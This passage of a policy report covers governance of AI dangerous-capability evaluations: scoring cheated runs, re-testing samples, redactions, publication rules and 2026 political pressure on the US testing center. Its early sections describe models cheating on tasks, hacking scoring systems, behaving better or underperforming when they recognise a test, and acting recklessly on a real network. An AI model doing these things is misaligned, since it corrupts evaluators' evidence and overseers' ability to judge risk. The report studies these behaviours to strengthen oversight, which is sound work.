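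Staff then have to decide how to score the runs in which a model cheated. Suppose a model attempts a task 100 times. It succeeds honestly 50 times, succeeds by cheating 12 times and fails 38 times. Its score is 62 percent if staff count cheating as success, 50 percent if they count it as failure, and 57 percent if they drop the runs with cheating. If the facility had set its alarm level at 55 percent, the finding would depend on which rule staff chose.

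Before the first run, staff should write down how they will score cheating. For a test of capability, it usually makes sense to count cheating as failure and report the number of cheating attempts separately. But a model that breaks into the scoring system has also shown some hacking skill, and a finding about hacking ability should include that.

### Models that recognise a test

Test awareness is harder to handle than cheating because the transcript may look normal. A model that recognises a test might follow the rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use. It might also perform below its real ability.

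Good behaviour in a test is less informative than demonstrated ability, because it shows only how a model behaves in similar conditions. If a model completes a dangerous task without cheating, it has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test.

Staff can build two versions of the same task, one obviously artificial and one made from realistic files and messages, and compare the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better in the artificial version, they should not assume that it will behave as well outside the facility. Similar behaviour in both is mildly reassuring, but the model may have recognised both as tests. Staff should also record how often the model mentions being tested in its reasoning, though a low count is weak evidence that it didn't suspect a test, since models often leave relevant things out of their reasoning.

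Models can also mistake real systems for simulations. In one of Anthropic's incidents in 2026, a model's reasoning treated a real company's network as a simulation. When a model behaves recklessly, staff therefore should not assume it did so because it knew nothing was at stake.

### How the Navy found false samples at Hunters Point

These problems can mislead honest testers, but a dishonest tester can also change what goes into the test, as happened at Hunters Point, a former naval shipyard in San Francisco. The Navy hired the engineering company Tetra Tech EC to test the site for radioactive contamination and remove any excess, so that the city could redevelop the land. The same company did the cleanup and collected the evidence that it had worked. Its contracts were worth $261 million, according to ENR's *Tetra Tech-U.S. Cleanup Dispute in San Francisco Grows*.

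An NRC investigation found that two workers deliberately falsified soil samples between late 2011 and the summer of 2012. They dug soil from areas they expected to be cleaner and recorded it as coming from the right place. A laboratory could have analysed that soil perfectly and still produced a false result. An AI tester could similarly mislead by running a sound test on a weaker version of the model, or by leaving out the runs that went badly.

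The U.S. Navy (2018) said that it had discovered the falsification through its normal review procedures. The NRC confirmed that the Navy did so before releasing any of the land concerned. Other checks were less effective. A 2012 inspection found no violations, according to an NRC email. A man had brought nine concerns about the company to the NRC in January 2011, and his file was not closed until June 2014. The NRC later proposed a $7,000 fine for the false samples.

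For several years this looked like misconduct by two employees, and the company has argued in court that the claims against it come mainly from those samples. Then in 2016 a former technician, Anthony Smith, told NBC Bay Area that his supervisors had ordered him to swap suspect soil for clean soil. The U.S. Navy responded by reviewing more than 900,000 results, and says it found evidence of potential falsification and concluded that the company's data was not reliable. ENR's *Radioactive Soil Scandal Continues at Former San Francisco Naval Shipyard* reported that former employees also described scanning soil too fast to detect radiation.

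Two supervisors went to prison for eight months each. In August 2026 the company agreed to pay $57 million to settle the government's allegations, and nearly $12 million of it will go to seven former workers who reported the fraud, according to Mission Local (2026). Peoples Gazette's *Tetra Tech to pay $57 million over falsifying soil test results* (2026) reported that the government also alleged the company had collected award fees it had not earned. The cleanup may take another decade.

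The Navy's routine review caught the first false samples, but the Navy did not examine everything until a witness prompted it to. A sponsor of AI tests needs both routine reviews and witnesses. Its officials should look for records that cannot be true. According to the government's lawsuit, Tetra Tech's database showed the same technician scanning different places at the same time. The equivalent at an AI facility might be a transcript with no matching computer use, or two supposedly separate runs with identical text.

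Neither method replaces taking new samples. The Navy now pays a separate contractor to watch the sampling and sends the soil to outside laboratories, and regulators can collect their own samples. Taking a few unannounced repeat samples in 2011 would probably have cost much less.

### How many evaluations to repeat

Suppose someone at the example facility has altered five of the year's 40 results. The sponsor picks four evaluations at random and has an outside tester repeat them. The chance that all four are sound is

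35/40 × 34/39 × 33/38 × 32/37 ≈ 0.57,

so the sponsor has a 43 percent chance of picking at least one altered result. If the same thing happened every year, the chance over three years would be 81 percent.

| Evaluations repeated | Cost at $1.5 million each | One altered result | Two altered results | Five altered results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $6 million | 10% | 19% | 43% |
| 8 | $12 million | 20% | 36% | 69% |
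| 12 | $18 million | 30% | 52% | 85% |
| 18 | $27 million | 45% | 70% | 96% |

Full repeats are too expensive to be the only check. Four take up a tenth of the budget and would usually miss a single altered result. Random selection is also as likely to pick a minor update as the year's most dangerous model, so the sponsor should add to the selection any finding that would allow a particularly risky release.

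Rescoring a small part of an evaluation from its stored transcripts takes less work than repeating the evaluation, because nobody has to run the model again. Suppose an evaluation has 100 tasks and someone has changed the scores on 20 of them. If an outsider rescores 10 tasks picked at random, the sample has a 90 percent chance of including at least one changed score. But rescoring would miss a false transcript, the use of a weaker model or poor elicitation, just as checking the laboratory's arithmetic would have missed the swapped soil. The sponsor should therefore rescore part of each of the 40 evaluations and fully repeat at least four.

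The second tester must not see the first result. The sponsor should draw the sample only after the operator has filed its results, and should pay the second tester directly. AISI or another FFRDC might do the work. The developer's access agreement has to allow for a second tester from the start. Otherwise, the developer could block a back-check by refusing access.

Some disagreement between two testers is normal. If a model has a 60 percent chance of solving each of 100 tasks, the scores from two properly conducted runs will differ by 14 points or more roughly one time in twenty. The sponsor should decide beforehand how large a gap requires an investigation. If the testers never disagree, the sponsor should find out whether the second has been seeing the first one's scores.

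### Who signs, and when a finding expires

The person who negotiates access with developers should not have the final say on a finding, because a harsh conclusion could make the next negotiation harder. Instead, the lead tester should sign to confirm that the methods and results are accurate, and a reviewer who took no part in the tests should sign to confirm that the conclusion follows from them. Brundage and colleagues would also give the developer a structured chance to correct factual errors. The facility should keep each proposed correction and the response to it, so that the sponsor can see what changed between the draft and the signed version.

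A signed finding can go out of date quickly because developers adjust their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw it automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

An AI evaluation facility's finding about a model should lapse when the developer retrains the model, gives it significant new tools or weakens its safeguards. It should also lapse if someone elsewhere gets much better performance from the same version, because that means the facility's estimate was too low. A fixed time limit, perhaps six months, would cover changes that nobody reports.

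The example facility could not afford to repeat every evaluation after each change. If a short retest cost $150,000, a tenth of the cost of a full evaluation, the facility could pay for 40 retests, one for each finding, by giving up four full evaluations. It would run a full evaluation if a retest produced a very different score.

### Minimum contents of a finding

Brundage and colleagues would have every audit report cover its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A finding about a dangerous capability needs more detail:

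1. **The model.** The exact version, a digital fingerprint of its files if the facility holds them, the dates of testing, and the tools and safeguards in place.
2. **The question.** What the facility set out to learn, and the alarm level it chose, with proof that staff wrote both down before the first run.
3. **The testers.** Who chose them, who paid them, and any interest they have in the developer.
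4. **Access.** What the developer provided, what it refused, and how long the testers had.
5. **Elicitation.** The methods, staff time and computing power that went into getting the model's best performance.
6. **Results.** Scores with their uncertainty, the rule for doubtful runs, and the number of runs that staff excluded.
7. **Problems with the test.** Attempts to cheat, signs that the model recognised a test, and any reason to suspect leaked questions.
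8. **Checks.** Whether anyone repeated the work, what they found, and any written dissent from staff.
9. **The conclusion.** Whether the model exceeds the alarm level, does not exceed it, or remains undetermined, with the two signatures.
10. **Expiry.** The end date and the changes that would end the finding sooner.
11. **What the facility did not test.** The capabilities, languages, tools and types of user that it left out, and the reason for each.

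A facility will be tempted to keep its list of what it did not test short, because a long list makes its work look incomplete. But if testers try a model only in English and for only two days, a reader who doesn't know this may take "no evidence of serious help" as a sign that the model is safe. Suppose a model completes 31 of 50 planning tasks. The facility could report a success rate of 62 percent, with a likely range of 48 to 74 percent, and add: "We did not test laboratory work, languages other than English, or the model after further training. The developer refused to give us the weights."

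## Deciding who may delay, change or withhold a finding

The sponsor, its political superiors and the developer may each want to hold back a finding from people who need it, sometimes for good reasons. In 2026 the US government's own testing center lost two directors, reportedly received an order to stop publishing its model reviews, and came under closer White House control.

### The US testing center in 2026

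In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct the center, which was then called CAISI. He lasted four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributed his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted in February. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that the White House had stepped in, partly out of dislike of the company. It is less clear whether he also lost his job at the center. The Associated Press wrote that he was fired, but Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, withdrew an earlier statement that he would leave.

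A sponsor could reasonably refuse to appoint a director who has just left a developer, because that person has a conflict of interest. But a fair rule would cover former employees of every developer, and officials would apply it before hiring. If officials remove a director during their dispute with his former employer, the remaining staff may conclude that their own jobs depend on which companies officials favour.

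Chris Fall took over. On 5 May the department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Later that month the department removed the section on the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

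On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's story, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center was expected to keep testing models for the government's own use.

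Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He wrote that open findings help other researchers and that the center had usefully exposed security flaws in Chinese models (Budd, 2026). He accepted the administration's security concerns and asked it to let the center publish "to the extent possible". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) made the request sound firmer than it was, since the letter left the two officials to decide what was possible.

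Fall resigned in July after three months. *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief* (Mullick, 2026) reported that Raman would take over. The department said then that it could name a permanent director within weeks, but in November the center still had only an acting director, the head of its parent institute, NIST.

By October the center had its present name, which uses the president's preferred term, "super intelligence". On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the center. On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report in which two former officials, who would not be named, said the center's officials had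 been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about it.

It is harder to hold people to account for decisions made through an informal reporting line than through a formal one. If a report is withheld after a telephone call, there may be no document showing who stopped it or on what authority.

### What the center still publishes

NIST lists several publications since June, so the Associated Press's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong. They include assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. The first, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), appeared a month after the reported halt. The newest publication is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which announced draft guidance on 24 November and invited comments until 22 February 2027.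 Uplift is how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

None of the later publications on the list assesses a US developer's model, but that gap began before the June instruction. The last such assessment on the list seems to be a joint test with AISI from when the US center was still called the AI Safety Institute. The instruction may therefore have stopped fewer reports than the news coverage implied, or it may have stopped some that were nearly ready. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the center does not publicly list its completed evaluations.

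The newer reports do include American models for comparison. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attacked a simulated corporate network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps with their safeguards switched off. The assessment was published a week after Kimi K3's release, so CAISI can evidently report quickly when officials allow it.

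### Security and influence

According to Gizmodo, the instruction to pause came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The concern is serious because an attacker could learn from a detailed report which model to use and where its safeguards fail. It may also partly explain why the center still publishes on Chinese models, since anyone can download many of them and run the same tests.

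The Kimi K3 assessment shows that evaluators can publish substantial findings without providing instructions for an attack. It reports the success rate and the safeguards' failure to prevent attempted attacks, but not how to repeat them. A similar report on an American model could wait until the developer had fixed the weakness. The security argument supports removing details and setting a delay much more than it supports a pause with no announced end date.

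Classification also doesn't explain a general pause in publication. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. An unclassified result can still be too sensitive to publish, but someone should have to make that case for each result.

The argument for moving the center closer to the White House is that it would give the center more influence. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed why the center's leaders needed to be nearer decisions on AI. Others told the Associated Press that the move could bring the center prominence and perhaps more money. They may be right, because a careful finding achieves little if no senior official reads it. Transformer, which criticised the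 administration's treatment of the center, also wrote that US testing had little influence over real outcomes.

Senior officials can receive findings early without controlling what the public sees. A sponsor that wants both influence and credibility should give these officials the findings on the day the testers sign them, and let someone else decide on publication.

### Pressure through the budget

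A government can also weaken findings by shrinking the office that pays for them. Congress created the Pentagon's office for operational testing in 1983 to judge whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He called some of its functions redundant and not required by law. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

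The salaries of about fifty people would account for only a small part of that sum, so most of the saving had to come from elsewhere, presumably outside support and testing work. The office had long relied on analysts from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs FFRDCs. Such a nonprofit can keep its contract and all its rules on independence and still lose work because its sponsor no longer has the money or staff to commission it, whether or not the cut was meant as a punishment.

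In AI testing, a smaller budget would probably also make models look safer. Suppose the sponsor cuts the example facility's budget from $60 million to $45 million but still expects 40 evaluations. The average evaluation would cost $1.125 million instead of $1.5 million. Staff would have less time for elicitation, so some models would get lower scores for dangerous capabilities. Nobody would have altered a result, and a reader might take the lower scores as good news. It would be more honest for the facility to do 30 evaluations properly and name the models it did not test.

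### What a developer can remove

METR's two reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 show how a developer can limit what an outside evaluator publishes. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. In that review, METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. METR also said that examples withheld from the public version made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

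METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it published in November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

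That reason is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research could be both dangerous and commercially valuable. But the company that chose the redactions also benefited from them. A neutral person with access to the full text might have agreed with every redaction, and readers would then have had more reason to accept them.

METR's warnings to readers are worth copying. In October it disclosed which way the missing examples had moved its opinion, so readers could trust Anthropic's monitoring a little less. In November it disclosed that the strongest evidence was missing, which was useful, but readers still had to take the estimate largely on trust. An evaluator should always disclose whether the withheld evidence makes its conclusion more or less worrying, unless doing so would reveal the secret.

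Both reviews contained unwelcome conclusions, so Anthropic evidently tolerates some criticism. But we can't tell from them how a veto works in general, because the public might never learn of a review that a developer blocked. A public facility should not accept any veto.

### Four publication rules

A sponsor can choose among four basic rules, and can use different ones for different findings.

| Rule | What the public gets | Best use | Main danger |
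|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything by default | The full finding as soon as it is signed | Methods, and results that give an attacker no help | Staff may overlook a harmful detail |
| Delay for repairs | The full finding after a fixed period | A weakness that the developer can fix | Officials may keep extending the delay |
| Public summary with a secret annex | The conclusion, its uncertainty and the gaps in testing | Biological, chemical and cyber tests | The summary may sound milder than the annex |
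| Full secrecy | Nothing, or only the fact that a test took place | Results that would themselves expose a classified secret | Outsiders cannot notice errors or pressure |

A public summary with a secret annex seems the best default for findings about dangerous capabilities. Most readers need to know whether a model exceeded the alarm level, how sure the testers are and what they did not test. They don't need the prompts that produced a working attack. The person who signs the full finding should also sign the summary, to confirm that both support the same conclusion.

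Delays should be short, because findings go out of date. If a finding lapses after six months, a 90-day delay uses up half that time. A 30-day limit, with one 30-day extension for a repair already under way, would leave at least four months.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The last three are to coordinate with the affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance covers incidents rather than risk findings, but the same order would suit a finding about an unrepaired weakness. The National Security Agency co-wrote the guidance, so even an intelligence agency accepts that some public reporting is compatible with security.

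Full secrecy should require a separate decision for each finding, with an end date. Otherwise the published findings can mislead even if every one is accurate. Suppose ten of the example facility's 40 findings in a year exceed the alarm level, and the sponsor withholds six of them. The public sees 34 findings, of which four, or 12 percent, exceed the level, while the true share is 25 percent.

### Public reports from nuclear sites

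The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has shown that an overseer can publish regularly about classified work. Its weekly reports on the 2013 pause at Los Alamos identified the problems the laboratory was addressing without explaining how to make a weapon.

The board's procedure for formal recommendations is also useful. The energy secretary gets a limited time to comment on a draft, the board decides the final text, and the secretary must then answer it publicly. This gives the department a fair chance to correct mistakes without letting it rewrite the criticism.

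The example applies best to reports on containment failures and working practices at an AI facility. It is less helpful for risk findings, whose main result may itself be sensitive. The board suspended many of its routine reports in July 2026, so a long habit of publishing is weak protection. A sponsor should therefore put the duty to publish in the contract or, preferably, in law.

### A procedure for disputed findings

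The following rules would apply to the example facility, and their time limits are proposals. The rules cover only publication, so the operator should still tell the sponsor and the developer about an urgent danger on the day it finds one.

1. **A public register.** *Every evaluation gets a number on a public list before testing starts, and the list shows whether its finding is published, delayed or secret.* If the model's name is secret, the number still appears. A sponsor could evade the rule by calling an awkward evaluation a pilot or a research project. The contract should therefore let the operator charge testing costs only to a registered number.

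2. **Fifteen working days for objections.** *The sponsor and the developer receive the draft at the same time, and the operator may publish if neither objects by the deadline.* A developer could save its main objection for the last afternoon or hold back the data needed to answer it. The operator may take ten more working days to deal with a late point, but only the operator can decide that it needs them.

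3. **Redactions with reasons.** *A log records who asked for each cut, why, who approved it and when it expires.* The published text marks every gap, and the testers add whether the missing evidence makes the conclusion more or less worrying. The obvious way round this is to write "security" beside everything. The contract should list a few narrow grounds, such as working instructions for an attack, and the independent panel that visits the facility should check a sample of cuts against the full text each quarter.

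4. **No outside changes to the conclusion.** *The sponsor and the developer may correct facts and attach a reply, but only the two people who sign the finding may change its conclusion.* Pressure could come before a draft exists, in a call to the lead tester or the operator's chief executive. Staff should log every contact about a likely result from the first day of testing, including calls from officials outside the sponsor. People can still talk without recording it, so the testers also need the protected reporting routes that cover other problems.

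5. **Automatic delivery to the legislature.** *Thirty days after signature, the operator sends the full finding and its annex to a named committee, whether or not anyone is still arguing about the public version.* An official could try to block this by classifying the annex above the level that the committee's staff may read. The committee needs cleared staff and secure storage before the facility opens. In the United States this rule should be in a statute, because a contractor that sent classified material to Congress against its sponsor's orders would be taking a large legal risk.

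6. **An appeal body.** *The independent panel settles disputes over redactions and delays within ten working days.* A government could disable the panel by not replacing members who resign. If the panel can't meet, the operator's proposed summary should go out, with disputed technical details left in the annex. An empty panel would then give officials no extra time.

7. **Funding for three years.** *The legislature commits $180 million in advance, and the sponsor may change the budget only for the next period.* The sponsor could release the money slowly or demand more evaluations for the same amount. Each published finding should already show the staff time and computing power spent on elicitation, so a steady fall would be visible. A determined legislature could still cancel the money, but it would have to do so openly.

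The process takes 35 working days, or seven weeks, if both parties object, the operator uses its extra time and the panel hears an appeal. That is slow for a model about to be released. The register should therefore show immediately that a finding is in dispute, even though it can't yet show the result.

### Whether a contractor could resist better

Civil servants have some legal protection against dismissal, but their superiors can reassign them or forbid them to publish. Even so, government bodies sometimes disclose problems, as AISI did when it promptly gave an account of its own failure in July.

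A contractor has some advantages over a unit inside a ministry. It has its own board and chooses its own director, so a minister cannot simply replace the person who signs the findings. If the contract lists the grounds for removal, the contractor can also challenge a dismissal that follows an unwelcome result. A university or nonprofit with other income can refuse to continue and explain why.

Its weakness is that an operator funded by one sponsor may soften a report without being told to, because renewal is a year away and its staff will lose their jobs if the work stops. The public may also find it harder to learn what happened, since US freedom-of-information law covers agencies' records but generally not records that only a contractor holds. Giving the sponsor ownership of all test records helps with this, but it also lets the sponsor claim control over their release unless the contract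 separately gives the operator the right to publish.

A contractor with a firm right to publish and three years of guaranteed funding can probably resist pressure over a single finding better than civil servants can. Without those protections it is probably worse placed than they are, because officials can get the result they want by waiting for the contract to end. A sponsor can check the register for early signs of this, such as delays that cluster around one developer's models or more summaries that end in "undetermined" as renewal approaches.
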